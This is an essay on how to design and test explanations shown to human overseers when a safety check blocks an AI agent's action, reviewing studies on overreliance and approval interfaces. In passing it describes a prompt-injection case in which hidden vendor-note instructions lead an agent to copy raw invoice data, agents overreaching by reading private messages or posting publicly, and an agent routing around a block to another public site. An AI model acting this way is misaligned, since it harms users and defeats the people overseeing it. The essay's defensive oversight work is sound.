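The paper's figures only partly support the claim in its abstract that reasoning traces and one-sided reasons make people accept answers whether or not they are correct, and that only two-sided arguments improve people's ability to tell right from wrong. One-sided reasons raised acceptance of right answers by 14 points and of wrong answers by 4. The reasoning trace raised acceptance of right answers by 15 points and left acceptance of wrong answers unchanged.

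The last column shows that people who saw the trace and people who saw two-sided arguments both judged 60.4% of the answers correctly. But people who saw two-sided arguments accepted wrong answers least often, which matters most when a wrong answer is a dangerous action.

The sample is too small to rank the formats. The percentages imply that each group made about 100 judgements of wrong answers. With that many, two groups could easily differ by up to 14 points by chance, and by more if some participants were more trusting than others. The widest gap, between one-sided reasons and two-sided arguments, was only 11 points. The result is a good reason to run a larger experiment, and two-sided arguments are easy enough to try in the meantime.

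Participants were poor judges of whether a trace helped them. When they rated a trace as helpful, they accepted 87% of the answers and judged 56% correctly. When they rated it as unhelpful, they accepted 36% and judged 67% correctly.

Tim Miller proposed replacing recommendations with evidence for and against each possibility. He and Michaela Benk later compared the two designs in an online experiment with 290 people (*Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, 2026). Performance was identical, but people who received recommendations required less evidence before reaching a judgement, which changed the errors they made. Experts were as susceptible to this effect as novices.

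Equal performance can hide such a change. In an invented example, two overseers each review 100 actions, 50 of them dangerous. One stops 40 dangerous actions and 10 harmless ones. The other stops 45 dangerous actions and 15 harmless ones. Both are right 80 times, but the second needs less evidence to stop an action. A team might prefer either overseer, depending on whether missed dangers or needless interruptions do more harm. It wouldn't want the format of an explanation to shift overseers from one approach to the other without anyone noticing.

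### Length is taken for knowledge

A longer explanation can raise confidence even when it adds nothing useful. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2025), Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues asked people to read language models' answers and estimate how likely each was to be correct. With the models' default explanations, people overestimated how accurate the answers were. Longer explanations raised their confidence further, although the answers were no more accurate.

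The habit of trusting longer explanations may come from dealing with people. Someone who can write a page about a server fault has usually looked into it, because writing a page takes effort. A language model can produce a page as easily as a sentence, whether or not it has any evidence, so the length of its explanation is much weaker evidence that it has investigated.

The reasons layer for the blocked upload had six entries. A designer could add the report's size, the classifier's version and the exact time of each step. These details would be true and would make the block look better investigated, but they wouldn't help the user tell whether the report may be public. They belong in the record layer.

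A fixed template can cause the same problem. If every reasons layer must fill six headings, a model will find something to write under each one, even when the block it is explaining rests on one weak cue. Designers should let the layer shrink to match the evidence, down to one sentence when the safety check returned no verdict.

Steyvers and colleagues also reworded the explanations to reflect the model's internal confidence. People's confidence then came closer to the model's, and they became better at telling right answers from wrong ones. This remedy requires a model whose internal confidence is a reasonable guide to its accuracy, so a team would need to check that for its own safety system.

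### Having an explanation feels like understanding

People tend to think they understand how things work better than they do. In 2002, Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil named this the illusion of explanatory depth. The cognitive scientist Steven Sloman describes their method in *You Do Not Think Alone*, an interview with Cook. Rozenblit and Keil asked people to rate how well they understood everyday objects such as zippers, toilets and ballpoint pens, and the average rating was around the middle of a seven-point scale. When then asked to explain in detail how the objects worked, most people struggled, and afterwards they lowered their ratings.

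In *I Think I Get Your Point, AI!* (2021), Chromik, Eiband and colleagues looked for the same illusion in users of AI. They showed non-technical people how much each factor had contributed to an AI model's individual decisions. Forty people took part in supervised sessions and 107 online. Participants formed an idea of how the model worked in general from these single cases. When the researchers tested that idea, participants' sense of understanding fell.

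An overseer who has read the reasons for ten blocks could make the same mistake. They might feel that they know how the classifier makes decisions, then be surprised by its next one. Asking them to predict that decision before they see it would quickly show whether they understand the classifier.

Later studies used text written by language models. In another experiment by Cohen and colleagues, 27 people answered each visual puzzle three times: alone, after seeing the AI's answer, and after seeing an explanation, which was either written text or a heatmap over the image. They were right 37.0% of the time alone, 49.8% with the answer and 48.8% with the explanation. Their confidence hardly changed after they saw the answer but rose after they saw the explanation. This is very close to a pure case of false confidence, although the sample was small and the stages always came in the same order,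 so confidence may have risen partly because people were looking at the puzzle for the third time.

People may be satisfied with a statement that has the form of an explanation but no useful information. Shymanski and colleagues found in 2025 that users were as satisfied with these "placebic" explanations as with ones they could act on. An example would be "The check blocked this action because it violated the policy on blocked actions."

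Reading an explanation can also replace looking at the evidence. *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling* (2026) reports an eye-tracking study of people considering an AI's advice about a hospital's shift plan. When an explanation was present, people looked more at it and less at the plan they were deciding about. Several said that explanations made them more willing to act on the advice, but explanations did not significantly change how many suggestions participants accepted or how confident they were.

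That result is partly reassuring, because the explanations did not measurably worsen people's decisions. But if the advice had contained an error that people could find only by checking the plan, they would have been less likely to notice it. For a blocked action, the equivalent of the plan is the request and what the agent tried to do, which is another reason to keep both in the first layer.

### Layers that nobody opens

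Layered explanations risk creating false confidence. Most overseers will read only the first layer, and the presence of a reasons layer and a record layer may convince them that someone has checked the facts, or that they could easily do so themselves. A brief search found no direct tests in which people see the same AI explanation with and without a deeper layer that they leave unopened, so the case for this effect has to rest on related evidence.

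Psychologists have shown that people can feel they understand something because somebody else does. In four experiments for *Your Understanding Is My Understanding*, Steven Sloman and Nathaniel Rabb told people about newly discovered natural phenomena without explaining them. The first experiment had 69 participants. Those who read that scientists understood the phenomena rated their own understanding at 2.42 out of 7, compared with 1.79 for those who read that scientists did not, according to Brown University (2016), where Sloman works.

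The second experiment is closer to a layered explanation because it varied whether other people could access the scientists' knowledge. The Association for Psychological Science's *Believing That Others Understand Helps Us Feel That We Do, Too* reports that the 106 participants rated their own understanding at 1.93 when scientists understood the phenomenon, 1.77 when scientists understood it but had to keep it secret, and 1.63 when scientists didn't understand it. Participants felt they understood most when an explanation was available, even though none of them read it. The differences were small, all the ratings were near the bottom of the scale, and participants had no decision to make.

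*Nudging Sustainable Choices through LLM-Generated Recommendation Explanations* (Halimeh, Jannach and Müller, 2026) cites 2020 work by Hirschmeier and Schoder on public radio recommendations as an indication that users can feel a sense of transparency and trust without consulting the explanations, as long as they know the explanations exist. This secondhand finding describes almost exactly the effect to worry about in explanations of AI risk, although a poor radio recommendation does the listener little harm.

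Links to sources seem to have a similar effect. In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025) showed people a chatbot's answers with zero, one or five citations. People trusted answers with citations more, even when the citations were random. Those who checked the citations trusted the answers less. Checking may have lowered their trust, or people who already had doubts may have been more likely to check. An overseer who sees "Record B" after a sentence may trust the sentence more without knowing whether Record B supports it.

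In *Why should I trust you?*, Nizette, Hammedi and colleagues (2025) varied whether explanations in AI-based services appeared automatically or on demand. They studied consumers' trust and acceptance, so their experiment doesn't address whether unopened explanations worsen people's judgment.

People do not always read explanations, and they sometimes avoid them on purpose. *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (Spillner, Ringe and colleagues, 2025) reports that participants often spent surprisingly little time on the explanations they were shown. *Employees Aren't Questioning AI Advice Enough* (Rand, 2026) describes an experiment by Alex Chan of Harvard Business School in which participants acted as loan officers. They often chose not to see why an AI had rated one borrower as riskier than another, although the explanation could have revealed that race or gender had played a part.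 They were most likely to skip it when their bonus depended on the loans being repaid.

The user with the blocked upload also has a reason not to open Record B, since they want the report delivered and the record might show that an earlier copy is already public. A designer can reduce the temptation to skip it by putting the decisive fact in the link's label. A user who reads "1 earlier transfer to an outside address" learns about the transfer without clicking, whereas "Record B" or "Full evidence available" shows only that evidence exists. If the system didn't look for earlier transfers, the label should include that fact. Nobody seems to have tested such labels with overseers, but they don't imply that readers have checked evidence they haven't opened.

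### When explanations help people catch errors

Cohen and colleagues found that fluent explanations were unhelpful for visual puzzles but helpful for logic questions. In the logic study, they gave 80 people ten questions each from the American law school admission test, with help from an AI that was right 60% of the time.

| What people saw | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| AI's answer and its probability | 47.0% |
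| AI's answer only | 48.5% |
| Answer and an explanation by a human expert | 55.5% |
| Answer and an explanation by a language model | 72.5% |

Only the group with the language model's explanations did better than the AI alone. It also found the right answer most often when the AI was wrong, 47.5% of the time compared with 35.0% for the group that saw probabilities. So fluent text didn't stop these people from noticing mistakes.

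Cohen and colleagues caution that the task, the model and the style of explanation all differed between their experiments. One likely reason for the contrast, which SmarterArticles suggests, is that one kind of explanation is easier to check than the other. When the explanation is that an argument confuses correlation with cause, the reader can reread the passage to check. To test a written account of a visual pattern, the reader has to turn the words back into shapes, and most people won't bother.

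Helena Vasconcelos and colleagues had developed a general version of this idea in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2023). They proposed that people weigh the effort of engaging with a task or an explanation against the benefits and drawbacks of simply relying on the AI. In five studies, 731 people tried to find the way out of mazes with help from a simulated AI. The difficulty of the maze and the explanation, as well as the money at stake, affected how much people over-relied on the AI. The researchers believed some earlier studies found no benefit from explanations because the explanations hadn't made the AI's answers much easier to check.

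An explanation can discourage checking by making a verdict seem more reliable, or encourage it by making the check quicker. Suppose an overseer thinks there is a 5% chance that a verdict is wrong, and that acting on a wrong verdict would waste an hour. If checking always reveals an error, it saves three minutes on average, so a two-minute check is worth doing. Now suppose a fluent explanation lowers the overseer's estimate of the chance of error to 2%, although the real chance hasn't changed. Checking now seems to save only 72 seconds, so the overseer skips it. If the explanation also links to the deciding line of the log, so that checking takes 30 seconds, it seems worth doing again. Real overseers don't calculate like this, but they seem to respond to the same factors.

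The findings mostly suggest that an explanation reduces overreliance when it lets people easily check the system's answer against something other than the explanation, and when they have the knowledge and motive to do so. Otherwise, it mainly persuades them to accept the answer.

Lane and colleagues' results fit this. Reasons affected how far evaluators followed the AI on matters of opinion, but had no significant effect on criteria they could compare with facts in the proposal. After the AI rejected a proposal on objective criteria, evaluators who clicked around more also overrode the AI more often, especially when it had given reasons. In the convoy experiment, a reason such as dense fog likewise helped people who could compare it with a commander's report.

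Evidence of an error only helps someone who knows enough to recognise it. In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023) gave 457 American clinicians written cases of patients with breathing failure. The researchers deliberately biased some of the AI models, for example towards diagnosing pneumonia in anyone aged 80 or over. The explanations were images showing which parts of a chest X-ray had influenced the model, so for a biased model they could highlight areas unrelated to the disease.

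The clinicians were right 73.0% of the time without AI. A biased model lowered their accuracy by 11.3 points without explanations and by 9.1 points with them, a difference that could easily be chance. The explanations didn't make matters worse, but they didn't keep clinicians from being misled by an error that was, in principle, visible on the screen.

Text explanations have since done somewhat better with doctors. Digital Health Insights describes a study in which language-model explanations didn't significantly improve physicians' accuracy beyond what the AI's prediction achieved. But the physicians' confidence became a better guide to whether they were right. Physicians know enough medicine to notice when an explanation doesn't fit the patient.

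In the *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) experiment, explanations raised the odds of a correct decision by 16%, a gain of two to four percentage points. Yet people overrode wrong advice about as often with explanations (37.7%) as without them (40.0%). The gain probably came from people accepting more of the right advice, not from catching more errors.

Incentives can encourage or discourage checking. Marcoccia and colleagues found that paying people for accuracy and penalising errors made them follow bad advice less, though they still said "I don't know" far less than people without AI. Chan's loan officers also had money at stake, but their bonuses rewarded repayment, and they avoided the explanations. Overseers judged on how quickly they clear the queue have little reason to check anything, however easy the designer makes checking.

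The condition also means that the same sentence can inform one overseer and only persuade another. The user whose upload was blocked can easily check "Your request mentioned only the drive", because they wrote the request and probably remember it. A security reviewer who gets the case an hour later can't check it without seeing the request.

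## Choosing the order of the layers and when to make overseers stop

The user whose upload was blocked can check an explanation against their own request, but what they read first will affect how carefully they check. If the message opens with the safety check's result, they judge the upload already knowing that a system flagged it as dangerous.

A designer has to decide whether to show every layer at once, whether to ask for the overseer's judgement before showing the system's, whether to interrupt the overseer for each case, and whether to use the same arrangement in all conditions. Experiments bear on the first three decisions, but only a few of those experiments involved people supervising agents.

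### Everything at once, or layers on request

If everything is on the screen, overseers can't miss the decisive fact by failing to click, but they still have to find it. Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) tested how much having to find it matters in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*. In one scenario, a user asks an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. Instructions hidden in a vendor's note lead the agent to copy raw invoice rows into a file, which it then asks to send to the auditor. The recipient is approved and the file name is ordinary, so the request looks harmless to anyone who doesn't connect it with the earlier copying.

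Each of 80 volunteers used one of four screens to judge 12 requests, half of which broke the user's instructions. The third and fourth screens contained the same facts, but the fourth also combined them into a sentence, just above the buttons, about what the action would do. It highlighted the supporting events and let people inspect them. The rates below are calculated from the approvals that Hossain and colleagues report.

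| What the screen showed | Hit rate | False alarm rate | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description of the action | 45.0% | 8.3% | 16.3 seconds |
| Exact details of the action | 56.7% | 10.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| Details, the user's instructions and a log in time order | 67.5% | 12.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| The same facts, organised around the consequence | 75.8% | 14.2% | 33.2 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from simply giving people the facts. Organising them probably helped too, but the evidence for that is weaker. After adjustment, the fourth screen reduced unsafe approvals by 7.9 percentage points compared with the log, with a plausible range from a 19.7-point reduction to a 3.8-point increase. The false alarm rate also rose slightly with each screen, so part of the higher hit rate may come from people being more cautious.

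The fourth screen made no difference when the danger arose through several intermediate steps. People approved 7 of 30 such requests with either screen. One sentence may be too short to explain such a chain, so the first layer might need to list the steps.

This comes close to testing a layered explanation, but the fourth screen still showed the agent's history. It supports assembling the evidence for the overseer more than hiding any of it.

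Detail that arrives in pieces can also distract users. *Progressive Disclosure* (Springer and Whittaker, 2018) compared overall feedback from an intelligent system with feedback given in increments. Users expected the incremental version, which was more transparent, to perform better, but changed their minds after using it. Their comments suggested that the increments distracted them and disrupted the simple rules they had formed about how the system worked. A second study suggested that users may benefit from simplified feedback at first, even if it hides possible errors.

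An overseer's job is to find errors, so an explanation shouldn't hide them, though hiding them might suit a consumer product. The first layer can leave out how the classifier works, but it should include any doubt that could change the overseer's answer.

Showing everything on the screen slows decisions, and people still miss facts that were in front of them. When layers open on request, hardly anyone opens them, and approvals take two seconds even when the record contradicts the summary. The safest compromise is to put the decisive fact in the first layer and let people open the rest.

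### Asking before telling

The case for asking first is that people then have their own view to compare with the system's. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested this in *To Trust or to Think* with 199 people recruited online. Participants looked at pictures of meals, picked the ingredient with the most carbohydrates and chose a replacement with a similar flavor. A simulated AI suggested answers and identified the right ingredient 75% of the time.

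Some participants saw the AI's suggestion and explanation immediately, in some cases with a note when the AI was unsure. Others used one of three designs intended to make them think:

- On demand: the suggestion appeared only if the participant clicked a button.
- Update: the participant answered alone, then saw the suggestion and could change the answer.
- Wait: the suggestion appeared after 30 seconds.

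The results for picking the right ingredient were:

| Design | Correct, all questions | Correct, AI wrong | Followed the AI, AI wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 42% | 49% | Not applicable |
| Explanation shown at once | 56% | 8% | 64% |
| The three thinking designs | 57% | 27% | 48% |

When the AI was wrong, people were more than three times as accurate if the design made them think, but they were still far less accurate than people who had no AI. These designs didn't improve accuracy across all the questions, so people must have been slightly less accurate when the AI was right, because they rejected or missed good suggestions. Whether that trade is worth making depends on how much harm each kind of error does. It probably is worth making when the action would permanently destroy data.

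The three designs didn't differ significantly from each other, so the experiment gives no reason to prefer asking for an answer first over a button or a delay. Participants found the thinking designs more complex. Across the designs, the more people liked and trusted the system, the worse they did when it was wrong, much as in the convoy experiment. People who enjoy effortful thinking gained more on average, and an overseer at the end of a long shift may not want to think hard.

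A designer can't completely hide the verdict on a blocked action, but the system can ask the user a question before it shows the rule and how often the rule has been right. For the blocked upload, it could ask, "Did you want this report on a public website?" The user can answer that from memory, without weighing anyone's argument. Asking "Is this action safe?" would be much less useful, because the user may have to guess.

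Asking overseers for their own answer first fails when they answer at random to get past the question. It also fails when nearly all of them switch to the system's view afterwards, or when none do. A team can see all three patterns by recording both the first and final answers.

Another way to protect the overseer's judgement is to divide the question. Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, compared two ways of using the language model GPT-5-mini to help people with the questions it was least confident about. In one, people saw the model's two most likely answers with a short explanation of each. In the other, the model split the question into smaller ones, answered those it was confident about and passed the rest to a person.

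Seeing the top two answers raised people's accuracy from 28.4% to 38.3%, about the same as the model alone. The gain was 17.4 points on questions the model had answered correctly but only 5.3 points on those it had got wrong, and the smaller gain could be chance. People also tended to fix on the first suggestion even when the second was right, so offering an alternative didn't reliably help them catch errors.

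Splitting the question into smaller ones didn't produce this lopsided pattern. Xu and colleagues attribute the difference to people answering the smaller questions without seeing the model's answers. But elsewhere in the paper, they say participants saw the model's proposed answers along with the full list of smaller questions. Their explanation can hold only if the first description is correct.

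Splitting also did not help with the tasks closest to AI oversight, which involved judging whether someone was being deceptive. The model split the surface topic of a conversation, such as gardening advice, into smaller questions, none of which covered whether the AI in it was behaving suspiciously. For safety interventions, a person should therefore choose the smaller questions in advance, such as "Did the user name this destination?" and "Has anything already left the computer?", rather than have a model generate them at the time. The participants were not experts, and the study used only one model.

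### Interrupting each time, or gathering cases

An immediate interruption reaches the overseer while they still remember the request and before the agent has gone further. Gathering cases to show together takes less of the overseer's attention and can reveal a pattern, such as three attempts in an hour to reach different public websites, but it only works if waiting does no harm.

*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) gives some reason to doubt many designers' hope that people will judge better if they are asked less often. In that study, 113 people from outside the software industry supervised an agent through a simulated day of email, travel and shopping. Seven of the agent's 18 actions went beyond what the day's tasks called for, such as reading private messages or posting publicly that the user was traveling.

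One group approved or denied every action. For a second group, an AI model let some actions through and left the rest for the group to decide. A third group set rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending, sending, deleting and private data.

| Design | Average number of requests | Overreach blocked | Overreach approved when people were asked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask about every action | 18.0 | 59.6% | 40.3% |
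| AI model reviews first | 10.0 | 53.9% | 46.1% |
| Standing rules | 10.9 | 39.6% | 66.8% |

People who set standing rules blocked the least. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which put off the decision, and then approved two thirds of the overreach they were asked about. The last column partly reflects who was asked, because people with a "never" rule didn't see those requests. But the middle column, which also counts automatic refusals, shows the same weakness.

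In the group with AI review, seven of the ten requests people saw were overreach, yet they approved nearly half. Filtering out harmless requests did not make them noticeably better at refusing the others.

The comparison has limits. Some of the overreach, such as a $12 travel insurance policy, may have been welcome, so approving it wasn't always a mistake. Yan also recruited extra people for the standing-rules group after the random assignment, and that group's difference from the AI-review group was not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. Eighteen actions are also too few to show the fall in detection that Anthropic saw after 50 or more prompts. In *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), a study of developers who use coding agents, the idea that people review less closely as requests accumulate is a hypothesis still to be tested.

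The same study suggests sorting actions by risk, so that some proceed automatically, some need approval and some never run. That is more promising than a general rule to interrupt less. Sorting by the system's confidence is riskier. On the deception tasks that Xu and colleagues used, the model's confidence did not indicate whether it was right, so a system that asked a person only when its confidence was low would have picked cases more or less at random.

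If a team interrupts overseers too often, their approvals will get faster and more alike over a session. Saving up too many decisions for one review will lead to bursts of approvals a few seconds apart, or to the agent working around a block before anyone has looked at it.

### Three questions from the fire service

Fire commanders face the opposite problem from a slow review. They recognise a situation and act, sometimes before considering whether the action suits the whole incident. A commander who hears that someone is trapped may send a crew in at once, although the smoke suggests an explosive backdraft. The remedy developed for the UK fire service doesn't try to stop commanders from recognising situations quickly. It adds a short mental check once an action has come to mind:

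- Why am I doing this? The commander names the goal.
- What do I expect to happen? The commander predicts the consequences.
- Are the benefits worth the risks?

Cohen-Hatton and Honey (2015), in *Goal-Oriented Training Affects Decision-Making Processes*, tested these "decision controls" in three experiments. All the commanders had about an hour of training, which included video of a car trapped in floodwater. At each of the video's 11 pauses, one group said what they would do next and why, following current practice, while the other group answered with the three questions in mind. Nobody received feedback on their answers.

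The commanders then took charge of simulated incidents. In virtual reality and on a training ground, they dealt with a house fire, a car crash and a burning skip behind a shop. In the third experiment, they responded to a real fire in a building deliberately set alight. The incidents included unexpected events, such as a failed water supply, to test whether the extra thinking slowed the commanders down.

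| Setting | Commanders | Times they looked ahead, standard and new training | Seconds to respond to surprises, standard and new training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virtual reality | 46 | 5.0 and 11.8 | 5.7 and 4.5 |
| Training ground | 10 | 3.2 and 4.8 | 2.6 and 1.8 |
| Live fire | 24 | 0.9 and 4.9 | 1.5 and 2.7 |

In all three settings, commanders with standard training usually went straight from assessing the situation to acting. Those who had learned the questions made explicit plans more often. They also looked ahead more, although the difference on the training ground could be due to chance. None of the differences in response time was statistically significant, but the live-fire experiment was too small to rule out a delay of a second or so.

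The trial shows that an hour's training can change how experienced commanders go about a decision, but Cohen-Hatton and Honey say they don't know whether it led to better decisions. The researchers coded the footage themselves, largely from what commanders said and did, so some of the change may be in how much commanders said aloud. The virtual-reality test also came within an hour of the training, when the questions were still fresh.

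The method spread quickly anyway. According to Cardiff University, the decision controls entered the national guidance on incident command and, in July 2016, the joint doctrine that UK emergency services use for major incidents. A national system for assessing command skills followed in 2019. *Decision-making*, the National Fire Chiefs Council's current guidance for commanders in control rooms, tells them to apply the controls after planning and before acting where feasible, or otherwise as soon as possible after acting. It also tells them to consider which cues they expect to see if the action works.

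Adoption isn't evidence of better decisions either. In the later sinkhole and apartment-fire simulation, commanders often departed from procedure in the wrong incident. Butler and colleagues doubt that more guidance and training of the same kind would fix this, because stress may cause commanders to make this choice. They recommend training people to decide well under stress.

The questions are also easy to apply to blocked actions, and they address a mistake that no description of the danger would prevent. For example, a user might agree that the public website was wrong and be about to reply, "Find another way to share it."

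- Why am I doing this? So that colleagues can read the report.
- What do I expect the agent to do? Possibly pick another public website.
- Are the benefits worth the risks? The reply saves a minute or two and could publish the report for good.

The second answer shows the problem. A better reply would be "Wait until I've logged in, then retry the drive, and don't use any outside site."

Lumbroso (2026), in *Cybernetic and Epistemic*, proposes a stricter version for the written record. Every consequential choice should come with a condition that would have reversed it, stated so that someone else can test it. An overseer might write, "I would have approved this if the report were the public summary." A reviewer can check that against the file, but can't check "looked unsafe." The overseer should write the condition before reading the agent's account, since they might otherwise repeat the agent's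 talking points as their own reasons, as the specialists did.

If every prompt included three questions, overseers would soon click through them without thinking, so the questions are better kept for approvals that nobody can undo. If the answers become identical from case to case, the check has stopped working.

### A fixed design, or one that adapts

A fixed layout lets overseers learn where to look. An adaptive one could show less to someone who is tired or overloaded. Margondai and Mouloua (2026), in *The Transparency Paradox in Explainable AI*, set out a mathematical model of when explanations help and when they harm. It treats a person's sense of control as something like a battery, which processing information drains. The main equation is:

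dA = μ(I) × A × dt + σ × A × dW

Here A is the person's sense of control, I is the amount of explanation, and dA is the change in A over a short time dt. The last term adds random ups and downs in attention, whose size depends on σ. The important part is the trend, μ(I):

μ(I) = μ₀ − βI − γI²

With no explanation, the sense of control grows at the rate μ₀. Each unit of explanation reduces that rate by more than the last because of the squared term. Margondai and Mouloua set μ₀ at 0.10, β at 0.05 and γ at 0.01. One unit of explanation then gives a trend of +0.04, so the sense of control still rises by about 4% every ten minutes. Four units give −0.26, a steep decline. The break-even point is about 1.5 units. In the model, people give up once their sense of control falls below a limit, which is lower for those with more working memory. At four units, a typical person would give up after about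 25 minutes.

The best policy in the model is to explain while the person feels in control and hasn't absorbed much, and to stop when the reverse is true. In simulations, this policy scored 7.8 for decision quality, compared with 6.4 for constant explanation and 4.1 for none.

All of this is assumed or simulated. The researchers based the parameter values loosely on earlier studies and chose a formula in which decision quality rises and then falls as information increases, so the conclusion that a moderate amount is best was built in. They cite Buçinca and colleagues as evidence for that curve, but that experiment varied when and how people saw explanations, not how much they saw. The simulations confirm that the computer followed the equations, but they don't test whether people behave that way. The researchers report that a test with human participants is under way.

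The published formula for the cut-off also conflicts with the text. According to the text, people with a stronger sense of control can take more information, but the formula gives them a lower cut-off. A developer who programmed that formula as a limit would stop these people sooner than others, even though they can take more.

Some of the human evidence conflicts with the model, at least over short periods. In Hossain and colleagues' experiment, the two fullest screens felt much more demanding than the basic prompt, but people using them caught more violations. The model may still hold for longer sessions, but designers shouldn't use it to decide what to withhold.

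Adapting to how an overseer feels also requires the system to guess their mental state, which could easily become surveillance. If it guesses wrong, it may remove a fact the overseer needed. It is simpler to adapt to what the system can observe: how much time there is, whether anyone can undo the action, and how much damage it could do. The layout stays the same, while the timing and the required steps change. If an overseer has already handled many cases, the system can hold the next one for somebody else instead of shortening its explanation.

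### A decision table

The table below proposes rules for these choices, inferred from the experiments and from practice in aviation and firefighting. Nobody has tested the rules as a whole. "Time" means how long the overseer has before waiting causes harm.

| Time | Can anyone undo it? | Severity | Shown first | Must be opened before approval | Until someone answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hours | Yes | Low | First layer, in a list of gathered cases | Nothing | The action waits, and the agent does other work |
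| Hours | No | Moderate or unknown | First layer at the next pause, with a question about the request | The record that could change the answer | The block holds, along with similar actions |
| Hours | No | High | First layer and a question, before the system's reasons | The reasons layer, the exact action, and the three questions | The block holds, the agent pauses, and a second person must agree |
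| Seconds | Yes | Low or moderate | First layer at once, with a stop button | Nothing | The agent pauses |
| Seconds | No | High | One line at once: what is happening, and what the system has stopped | Nothing before stopping; the record before restarting | The system stops the agent and cuts its outside connections |
| Seconds, and stopping also does harm | Either | High | First layer at once, to two people | Nothing | A fallback agreed in advance, such as switching to a backup system |

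Stopping should be easy, and approving should take more effort as the possible damage becomes harder to repair. This will raise the false alarm rate, so approval should require extra steps only where missing a danger would do much more harm than a delay.

Silence should never count as approval for an action that nobody can undo. In *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents*, participants supervised a recording of an agent, and letting it play on counted as agreement. That was reasonable for an experiment, but in real use an overseer who had stepped away would be approving every action.

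Blocking actions can also keep an agent from finishing harmless tasks. Hossain and colleagues tested an automatic gate that stopped every action their monitor classified as a violation or couldn't classify. Unauthorized actions fell from 52 to 6 in 120 attacks on one agent, and from 58 to 7 on another. But when the monitor received only part of the record, the gate reduced the share of harmless tasks completed to 77%. The researchers suggest sending uncertain cases to a person, with a note of what is missing.

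The last row covers cases where blocking isn't safe. If an agent is restarting a hospital's failing server, stopping it halfway may be worse than letting it finish. Someone who knows the system has to choose the fallback beforehand, because an overseer can't do it in ten seconds.

A team can also move an action to an easier row by making it easier to undo. *From Delegation to Action Approval* recommends checkpoints that let developers undo an agent's actions as well as its code changes. With a tested backup, a deletion that would have needed a second person may need only a line in a list.

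The blocked upload belongs in the second row. The check has stopped it, so the reply can wait. Nobody can reliably undo publication, since a stranger may copy the report within minutes. The severity is unknown because the check didn't cover the report's contents.

At the next pause, the user sees the first layer and the question "Did you want this report on a public website?" If they answer no, they don't have to open anything else before logging in to the drive and telling the agent to retry. If they answer yes, they first have to open the list of everything that left the computer and the note that the check ran without the report's contents. If the report includes customers' names, the case moves to the third row and a second person has to agree. In Claude Code's auto mode, the user would still have to publish the report themselves.

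Until the user answers, the agent can keep working on other tasks but can't send anything outside the company. If the system paused only this upload, the agent could try another public website while the user was still reading about the first.

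## Testing whether a layered explanation improves judgement

A team needs a test to know whether the decision table and the layers help its own overseers. The basic method is to replay past interventions for people who don't know how they turned out, vary the explanation each person gets, and count how often they decide correctly.

### Collecting the cases

Real interventions make the best test material, because invented ones tend to contain only the cues their author thought of. A busy team should have plenty to choose from. Anthropic reports that at the software company Gusto, about 10% of Claude Code sessions since mid-May 2026 included a denial by the classifier. At that rate, a team running 1,000 sessions a week would have about 100 with a denial.

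Two people who know the systems involved should read each full record and decide separately whether the action was dangerous and what reply would have been right. They shouldn't see the explanation under test, since it might persuade them.

Some cases have no right answer without more facts. scalex.dev's *Humans missed 1 in 3 threats approving AI agent commands* describes a browser game in which people approve or deny a coding agent's commands under time pressure. Players split almost evenly over a command that displays a settings file, because only some programmers keep passwords in that file. If the reviewers can't settle a case like this, the team should leave it out of the scoring.

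Players missed 11.7% of the plainly destructive commands but 35% of those that tried to access things like stored credentials, so a test made up mostly of mass deletions would make any explanation look more effective than it is.

The test set needs cases where the safety check blocked something safe and cases where it allowed something dangerous. If the set contained only correct blocks, an overseer who agreed with every block would get a perfect score.

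| | Dangerous action | Harmless action |
|---|---|---|
| Check blocked it | The agent tried to publish an internal report | The user had asked for a public post |
| Check passed it | The agent deleted shared files after a vague request | The agent deleted its own temporary file |

Overseers see an action that passed the check when a person has to approve it anyway, such as a change to a production database. The message then states that the check found no danger.

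Known mistakes are scarce, but a team can create more by changing one fact in a real case, such as the destination named in the user's request. The software that writes explanations in live use should also write them for these cases, because a mistaken block normally comes with an explanation as fluent as any other, and a clumsy one would reveal the mistake.

The team should also withhold some test cases from the people writing the explanations, who could otherwise tune their wording to those cases. When Apollo Research tested auto mode, it similarly withheld a set of attacks from Anthropic, so Anthropic couldn't tune the classifier to them.

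### Running the test

The team assigns each overseer at random to one design. Four designs would cover the main choices:

- the verdict with no explanation
- the first layer alone
- the first layer with links to the deeper layers
- all the layers open at once

The first layer should be worded identically in the second and third designs. If the overseers who have links feel more confident but judge no better, the links are creating false confidence. The comparison has to include everyone in both groups, including overseers who had links but opened none, because people who open links probably differ from people who don't.

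Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, gave each participant four problems that everyone saw and four drawn at random from a larger set. The shared problems made the groups easier to compare, and the random ones made the result depend less on a few odd problems. Participants earned $3 plus 25 cents for each correct judgement, and the bonus gave them a reason to read carefully.

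For each case, the team records:

- Decision: whether the overseer stopped the action, and what they told the agent to do next.
- Time: how long the overseer took from seeing the message to deciding.
- Confidence: how likely the overseer thinks it is that the decision was right, from 50% to 100%. The question comes after the decision and before any feedback.
- Layers: which ones the overseer opened, in what order and for how long.

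People may not read a layer even when it is open. In the browser game, players approved one command 64.7% of the time, even though the history just above the prompt showed that the command would send data to an outside address.

The team should choose its main measure before the test starts because, with four designs and several measures, some difference will probably look important by chance.

### Why ratings can't replace accuracy

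Asking overseers which explanation they find helpful could lead to the wrong design, though it would be much quicker than testing their judgement. In the experiment by Palod and colleagues, participants rated one-sided reasons as helpful 83% of the time, more than any other format, but the group that saw those reasons also accepted the most wrong answers. Stated trust is no more reliable as a guide, since the National Academies cite studies in which explanations raised trust without giving people any meaningful new information.

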